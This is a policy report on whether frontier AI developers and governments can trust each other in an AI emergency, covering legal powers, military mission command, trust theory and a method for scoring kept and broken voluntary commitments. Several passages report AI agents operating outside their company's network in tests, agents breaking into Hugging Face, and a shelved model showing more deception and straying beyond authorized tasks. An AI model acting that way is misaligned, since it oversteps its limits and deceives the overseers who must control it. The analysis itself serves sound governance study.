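# Trust between frontier AI developers and governments as a test of readiness for an AI emergency

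## Who would decide what in an AI emergency, and why trust matters

An AI emergency is an event involving an AI system in which serious harm could grow within hours or days, faster than governments ordinarily make decisions. Criminals might use a model to break into hospital computer systems across a country. A group of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, might start operating outside the network of the company that runs them, as some did during tests in 2026. In either case, the company would know most about the system and have most of the technical control over it, while the government would be responsible for public safety and hold whatever legal authority existed. Each would have to rely on the other to act well, without time to check. A growing record of promises, tests, political spending and incidents, mostly American and British, offers evidence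 of how far each could trust the other.

### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their staff train the models, hold the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it) and watch what the models do for customers and inside the company. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, treats national security as the government's job even where private industry leads the technology. But when CNAS announced the report, it described technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of private companies.

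Britain's main technical body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for the government and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on AI, and describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute sees models because companies let it, so it has reason to be wary of regulating them. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The institute also put its name to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an October announcement of new measures by the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government, which the National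 Cyber Security Centre signed too. According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the measures include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to an Associated Press story from that month, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns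 about independence.

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 on early government access to new models also assigns work to several larger agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the standards institute NIST (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Their tasks include creating a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for showing the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered emergencies.

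It is harder to say who would make the decision at the top. RAND, a research organization, assigns this role to the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Players in its "Day After AGI" exercises for policymakers act as that committee and recommend a response to an AI crisis. The "Super Intelligence Force" has been another candidate since October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify its powers when he announced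 it.

The Force has at least begun to deal with the companies directly. It oversees the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the six agreed to set up, by the end of the year, internal teams to monitor model safety (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Officials would probably try to reach those teams first in an emergency, if the companies do set them up.

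### Six decisions

An emergency could require at least six decisions, some within minutes of each other: whether to stop a training run, withdraw a model from use, cut off agents running inside a company, warn victims and officials, hand over logs, and resume service.

American officials have few laws written for an AI emergency. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary of the June order, quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Joint Commitment takes a similar approach, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. An official who wanted to compel a company would have to rely on a more general law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls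 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, and most of the six decisions fall into one of them. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government had already moved to address part of the problem in October by proposing a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

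| Decision | Who can physically do it | Legal power in the United States | Gap listed by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The developer's engineers; the data centre's operator, by cutting the power | No licence to suspend; general laws only | Controls on training; power to stop |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, while the model runs only on servers it controls; nobody, once strangers have copies of the weights | Export controls, as in June 2026 | Power to stop; safeguards for irreversible release |
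| Cut off agents inside a company | The developer's own security and engineering staff | No licence to suspend; general laws only | Controls on internal deployment; enforceable containment |
| Warn victims and officials | The developer; a victim or a government tester who notices first | California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025: 15 days to report a critical incident, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Mandatory incident reporting |
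| Hand over logs | The developer; a cloud provider for the part it holds | Subpoenas and search warrants | Statutory powers for model access |
| Resume service | The developer | Whoever ordered the stop, if anyone did | Independent verification of safety claims |

The European Union has gone further in law. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and may fine a company that refuses. But any fine would come long after the emergency began.

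In the first hours, the second column matters more than the legal ones. An official with a valid order still needs the company's engineers to carry it out and to report truthfully that they have done so. Cutting the power to a data centre avoids relying on them, but it can take down unrelated services and does nothing about agents that have already moved elsewhere. If the agents are inside the company, outsiders may not know that anything needs to be cut off. The company also decides what to log long before anything goes wrong, and a warrant cannot recover records that were never made.

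Stopping is also not always the safe choice. By late 2026 many businesses and public bodies relied on these models, and withdrawing them suddenly could do damage. Resuming is perhaps the most awkward of the six decisions, because the company loses money every hour the model is offline and only the company understands the repair in detail. The officials who must accept its assurance that the danger has passed may have nobody able to check it.

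### Delegated authority and mission command

Since the developer can usually act first, a government might decide in advance to give it delegated authority, which is the power to act in an emergency without first asking the body that would normally decide. International bodies could prepare similarly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends crisis protocols that institutions can activate without waiting for states to agree. It cites as a model the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

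Armies have long thought about how to delegate under time pressure, and their answer is mission command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the practice to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers had realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and could respond faster if they had authority to act. A ministry dealing with an AI company's engineers is in much the same position as that general staff.

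The doctrine cites an order from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army opposite him and go as deep into enemy country as he could. Grant set no plan of campaign, telling Sherman he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". But he asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman's reply six days later showed that he had understood the purpose. Under a similar order, an AI company might have to keep copies of a model from leaving its network, accept any loss of service, and report every hour. Its engineers would decide which machines to shut down.

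The Army lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state, and it sets the limits within which subordinates may improvise. Mission orders specify results but not methods. Disciplined initiative means using one's own judgement to further that intent, and risk acceptance means being willing to take reasonable chances in doing so.

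Competence, trust and shared understanding come first because the other four depend on them. A commander can write a statement of intent quickly, but subordinates can't use it unless they have the skill to carry it out and read the situation the same way. Commanders continually judge their subordinates' competence to decide how much to delegate. According to the U.S. Army, trust grows out of shared experience, and there are few shortcuts to building it. Shared understanding also takes time to build, and it fades unless people keep talking. All of this work has to begin before an emergency. The Army treats low trust, low shared understanding, or an unclear legal and ethical position as a reason to consider tighter control.

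The comparison is limited because an officer serves under military law, trained in the same schools as the commander, and has no shareholders. A company answers to investors and competes with firms that would gain if it switched off a product. Newly assembled Army units can start with basic trust because everyone in them knows the same doctrine, but officials and AI engineers have no such common training. The Army has found mission command hard even among its own people. While it was revising the doctrine, General Townsend admitted in an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training that left junior leaders little chance to lead. Companies would also find delegation confusing or insincere if a government formally gave them authority and then punished every independent decision.

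### Trust and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean several things. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account in management research, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable. One party expects another to do something important and accepts the risk, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This definition fits an AI emergency rather well, since the parties would be unable to monitor or control each other.

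The definition also excludes much that looks like trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that two parties can cooperate without trust if someone will punish cheating, if little is at stake, or if their interests happen to coincide. A company that shares its models with government testers, for example, may only want to avoid regulation. Governments should use penalties and incentives to reduce how much they rely on trust, but these are unlikely to eliminate the need for it. Penalties depend on detecting violations, and in the first hours of an emergency the company may be the only one that knows what it did.

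Trust is an attitude held by the party that relies on someone else, while trustworthiness is whether the other party would in fact act as expected. A minister might trust an untrustworthy company because its founder is charming, or refuse to trust one that would have behaved well. Some people are also readier to trust than others, whoever they are dealing with. A friendly summit is therefore evidence that the parties trust each other, but poor evidence that they are trustworthy. The trust deficit is the gap between the trust that an emergency arrangement needs and the trust that the parties' record justifies.

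Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company might be good at building models but bad at warning the public. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the party that relies on you, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles which that party finds acceptable, usually shown by consistent conduct and actions that match words. A company that consistently pursues only profit does not meet this standard unless the other party accepts profit-seeking as a principle. The model was built for one individual trusting another inside an organization, and benevolence in particular is hard to apply to a corporation. It may be safer to look for a company's willingness to make sacrifices for public safety.

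A party can have one of these qualities and lack another. An honest official who means well by everyone could still order a company to shut down the wrong data centre because nobody in the room understands where the agents are running. That official has integrity and benevolence but lacks ability. Such a mistake is plausible. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis of this kind, and that its hiring system typically takes months when days would matter.

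The official's mistake also shows why the government and the developer have to trust each other. A government that lets a developer act first relies on the developer's skill and honesty, while a developer that obeys an order based on secret intelligence has to trust that the threat is real, that the people giving the order understand the system, and that they are not doing a favour to a competitor. According to the Army's doctrine, soldiers take more initiative when they expect their commander to stand by the outcome. Similarly, a company will presumably report a problem sooner if it expects help than if it expects a leak or a public punishment. A developer that hands its logs to a testing center may also care a good deal about who else in the government can read them.

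Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the parties have learnt much about each other's goodwill. Governments and frontier developers have not known each other long, so the first evidence to examine is promises kept and broken, followed by whether government testers got the early access that companies had offered them. Lobbying and election spending give some idea of what companies want from government. The conduct of leaders and boards helps show whether a company would keep a promise after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter. The government's own behaviour must be examined too, since developers need to be able to rely on it. The incidents of 2026 come next, as the closest thing so far to a test under pressure. After reviewing this evidence, we can ask how well past conduct predicts conduct in an emergency, which powers to leave with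 developers, and what safeguards to add where trust is weak.

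## Counting kept and broken voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes publicly to a government but is not legally required to keep. Frontier developers have made several sets of them since 2023. They gave one set to the White House under President Biden, agreed at Bletchley Park that governments could test their models, and later gave another set to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. President Trump obtained a further set in September 2026, and some of the same companies helped to write a list of principles launched at Buckingham Palace that December. These promises are the most direct evidence of integrity because anyone can compare them with what the company later did. The comparison is difficult, though, because few of the promises came with a deadline and many concern things that happen inside the company.

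### How to code a promise

The first step is to copy out the promise as the company originally worded it. The copy should include any deadline, any conditions, and the evidence that would settle whether the company kept the promise. Companies revise their policies, so the original is worth archiving. Each promise then gets one of six codes.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did it on time, and outsiders can confirm this | A safety report comes out on the day of the model's release |
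| Late | The company did it after the deadline, or after the event it should have accompanied | The report comes out three weeks after the release |
| Broken | The time has passed and the company has not done it | The company never publishes a report |
| Rewritten before it bound | The company changed the promise before the condition arose | A company withdraws a promise to stop training before its models reach the danger level |
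| Too vague to judge | Reasonable people could not agree on what would count as keeping it | "Empower" the safety team |
| Impossible to verify from outside | The promise is clear, but only the company can see the evidence | A programme to catch employees who steal model weights |

A promise whose date has not arrived gets no code yet.

Suppose a company made ten promises. It kept four on time, kept two late, broke one and rewrote one. Another is too vague to judge, and the last cannot be verified. If only the promises confirmed as kept on time count, the company scores 40%. If late ones also count, and the rewritten, vague and unverifiable ones are left out, it scores six out of seven, or 86%. Both counts are honest, but it is better to publish all six tallies than a single percentage, and to give the number of days for anything late. A three-week delay may not matter much for a document,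 but a company that is habitually late would be a worry in an emergency.

It also helps to note what a company gave up to keep each promise. Keeping a promise is stronger evidence of a company's character when it means spending money or losing a lead over competitors. AI companies describe what their new models can do because that is how they sell them, so keeping a promise to describe capabilities is weak evidence.

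### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
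- protect model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people to recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports, outside analysis and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much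 of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

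For emergency planning, the scores on individual commitments matter more than the ranking. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and all had joined a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws.

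Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. These scores matter in an emergency because a developer cannot withdraw a model once thieves have copied it.

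Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, so a company with excellent security for its model weights that it never described scored zero, the same as a company with none. A reasonable objection is that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A detailed account of security can also help thieves, and companies may have no right to release some of what they share with governments. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

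Wang and colleagues accept most of these points, but reply that the companies made their promises in public and speak in favour of transparency. They add that, for each weight-security indicator, public documents alone showed at least one company meeting it, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Their rule is a fair measure of what the public can rely on, but less fair as a verdict on conduct. "Impossible to verify from outside" would describe most of the zeros better than "broken". An official who asks to see the evidence in private can sometimes learn more than the researchers could.

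The same study scored vague promises leniently. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images if they made no models that produce either. The table below shows how much four companies' scores change when such choices are made differently.

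| Company | Score as published | Leaving out weight security as unverifiable | Also leaving out sound and image labelling where the company makes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (25 of 30) | 85% (23 of 27) | 85% (23 of 27) |
| Anthropic | 80% (24 of 30) | 81% (22 of 27) | 78% (18 of 23) |
| Meta | 67% (20 of 30) | 74% (20 of 27) | 74% (20 of 27) |
| Cohere | 43% (13 of 30) | 48% (13 of 27) | 39% (9 of 23) |

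Removing the weight-security questions raises Meta's score by seven points and narrows its gap with OpenAI from 17 points to 11. Removing them is arguably justified, because the commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights and Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models. The order of these four companies is the same in every column, so the ranking is more robust than the percentages.

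A different method produced similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting. Neither exercise could establish whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies averaged 69% in the 2025 study, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance is companies continuing their existing practices.

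### Seoul and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul promises went further. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the companies also agreed to assess risks at every stage of a model's life.

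The promise to publish a framework is easy to code as kept or broken, because it had a date and produces a document. The promise to stop matters far more in an emergency, but it is nearly impossible to code because the company chooses the threshold (with advice from governments "as appropriate"), runs the tests and decides whether its precautions are good enough. Outsiders would learn of a breach only if the company admitted it or somebody leaked it.

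The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise is about a simpler duty, to report publicly on a model's capabilities and risks and explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, helped test it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, Google published a model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests, 22 days later, but the section on safety was brief. A 17-page account of the tests came on 28 April, 34 days after the release. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

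That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes their complaint of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which agencies and companies test each model and when.

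Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with outside firms such as Apollo Research, but that the institute had received the model only after its release. In April, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, had called the release "experimental" and said that Google had already run its safety tests and would publish a model card once the model was ready for full launch.

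The parliamentarians coded this promise as broken, but Google could code it as kept, since it did publish the reports and nobody had set a deadline. "Late" seems the right code for the report itself. The "experimental" defence is weak, because Google had opened the model to all its free users days before Doshi offered that defence. But "broken" is hard to justify, because the parliamentarians' request for a timetable suggests that the Seoul commitments lacked one. Google did worse on the duty to explain who had tested the model. It had not answered an earlier press question about government testing, and it named its testers five months after the release, when a journalist asked and a public accusation was about to appear.

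PauseAI UK campaigns against the rapid development of AI, and its director told TIME that it targeted Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. The group's motives hardly affect this case, since Google does not dispute the dates. But the choice of target makes Google look unusual, which it was not. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first model card. TIME reported that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 more than a month after releasing it in July 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, according to Nolan, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

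OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 shows that whether a company broke a promise can depend on which models the promise covered. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released. By September the wording had changed to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that trailed its competitors could keep improving its models without owing a report under the July wording, but would owe one for each new best model under the September wording. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1, so it could plausibly claim an exemption under either version. Google could not do the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as its best model and ahead of its rivals'. Fortune (2025) judged that the White House pledge almost certainly covered that model.

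### Withdrawing a promise, and keeping one at a cost

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is harder to code than any delay. The company had said since 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It argued that a pause by one company does little good if less careful competitors carry on, and could leave those competitors setting the pace. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has continued to call for restraint by the whole industry. Duball describes him as the loudest voice for pacing frontier development, and quotes him as saying after the White House meeting in September that the companies all need to work together.

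The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement from the critics in November 2026. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision as part of their case. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, was a safety adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI when he welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But rivalry cannot explain the whole list, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster.

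Competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to stop alone only matters when stopping is expensive. If a company withdraws the promise as that point nears, the public gets none of the protection it offered. The withdrawal is also in tension with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, which made no exception for what competitors were doing. But Anthropic announced the change openly, so officials can plan for it, which they couldn't do if the company had quietly stopped keeping its promise.

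The promise should be coded as "rewritten before it bound" if Anthropic's models had not yet met the condition for a pause. Anyone counting commitments should also record that the rewrite weakened the promise, since companies sometimes revise policies to make them stricter. An emergency plan should therefore not assume that Anthropic will stop by itself while its competitors continue, and it would be rash to assume that companies that never made the promise will do so.

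In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of the results of its own alignment tests. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

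Holding back the model is close to what the companies promised in Seoul, and OpenAI gave something up to do it, so it deserves more weight than publishing a report on time. It does not refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Outsiders have only the company's account of how it set the standard and how far the model missed it.

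The decision became public on 28 September. The next day, as Duball notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. The shelving may show that OpenAI learned from the break-in, which would be encouraging but would not show a long habit of caution.

### The promises of late 2026

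The Joint Commitment, which six companies signed in September, is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points, which work as layers:

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
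2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

This is better designed than the promises of 2023, because it creates people whose job is to notice when the company falls short. It also addresses a real failure, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the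 race between companies would reduce the risks. Trump himself cast some doubt on the commitment's third point when he said, in remarks that Duball quotes, that it was "very hard" for somebody to come and get into such complex models, as an outside auditor would have to do.

The Joint Commitment had no dates at first, so for two months nobody could have coded any of it as late. The White House and the companies set some dates on 3 December. The White House announced them in a statement that evening, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The table below shows the five commitments that Stan lists, with what outsiders could and could not check.

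| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders could check | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team's head and says to whom that person reports | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and its other business with the company | What the contract allows the auditor to examine |
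| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appears and contains dates | Whether the controls will work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Who sits on the committee and whether it met | What it learned and decided |

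Two of these promises have loopholes. A company that aims to hold a board meeting has not clearly broken its word if the meeting never happens. The promise about auditors covers hiring them but sets no deadline for their work, so a company could have a perfect record on 1 February 2027 without any auditing having been done. The controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas" for misbehaviour, but nobody has defined that phrase, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

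It is also unclear what repercussions, if any, companies would face for missing a date, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. However, when the Super Intelligence Force began work in October, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

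The Dumfries House Principles are much looser. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that promotes transatlantic discussion, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. It is unclear who has promised what. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and others as participants who contributed to the text, and adds that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Anyone counting kept and broken commitments would first need to establish which companies have formally endorsed the principles.

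Most of the ten principles are too vague to judge. For example, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" is hard to disagree with or break. The accompanying detail is sometimes more specific. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), one passage calls for people to be able to appeal to a human whenever AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about matters such as health, justice, education or security. Anyone could check whether a hospital or court that uses these companies' models offers such an appeal, though the hospital or court would share responsibility for the result. No organization has the job of checking. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

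The auditors will probably provide the first real evidence on the Joint Commitment. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired, what the auditor may see and whether the auditor may publish its findings. A company that answers only the first question will have kept its promise as written, but will have told the public very little about whether its controls work.

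## Checking whether governments got the early access they were promised

Governments planned to test new AI models themselves long before the White House asked AI companies to hire auditors. To do this they need pre-deployment access, meaning that a company lets government testers examine a model before its release. Such access would help in an emergency, because officials who have already tested a model know roughly what it can do and whom to call at the company. British ministers have claimed since 2023 that the leading companies agreed to provide it, but it is hard to establish what the companies agreed to or how much access the testers got.

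### What the companies agreed to

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June as a commitment to "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated this phrase with the companies without settling the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. A company could arguably meet the commitment by giving "priority" access to a model that was already on sale.

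Sunak claimed more that November, at the end of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. His *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. It also welcomes the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) treats the testing agreement as a commitment, but UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) notes that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

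The published text is the summit chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). It lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (A law firm's summary, Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, leaves out xAI.) These companies and the governments at the summit "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and "acknowledged" the need for rigorous assessment of new models before and after deployment. The statement does not commit any company to give the British institute a model, and nobody has found a fuller text that does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the institute in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), but neither promised it a model.

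The statement also divides the work by country. Governments are to ensure that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", and to work with other governments where appropriate. An American company could take this to mean that it owed access to the US government but not to the British government. However, the statement adds that governments remain responsible for protecting citizens wherever companies deploy a model, which gives the British government some claim to access too.

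Under the coding scheme for voluntary commitments, the Bletchley statement is too vague to judge. Sunak described it in much stronger terms than the text supports, and he had an interest in making the summit look successful. The June 2023 promise is better evidence of a commitment, at least for the three companies whose leaders made it, but the public knows of it only through Sunak's announcement and later press accounts.

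### The Politico dispute

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access to a model before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not shared them with the institute, according to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it.

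The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. People at other companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

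Clark's explanation is plausible for early 2024. TIME reports that British officials asked for the models' weights after the Downing Street deal, that the companies refused, and that officials later conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. The two sides also had to agree on how to stop company staff from watching the government's tests. Better procedures could solve these problems, but they would not have answered Clegg's objection to testing by many governments. The British and American institutes had just agreed to work together, however, and could have shared the testing.

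The Center for AI Safety concluded in its newsletter that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers objected that nobody could produce the early-access commitment, and the Center revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more exactly.

A participant in an online discussion of the story later reported private denials from people at the UK institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic. These people reportedly said that Politico was very wrong, that companies besides Google DeepMind were sharing models before release, and that they could not give details because information about unreleased models is secret. The denials are anonymous and second-hand, so they deserve less weight than Politico's reporting, although people inside the institute would know whether companies were sharing models.

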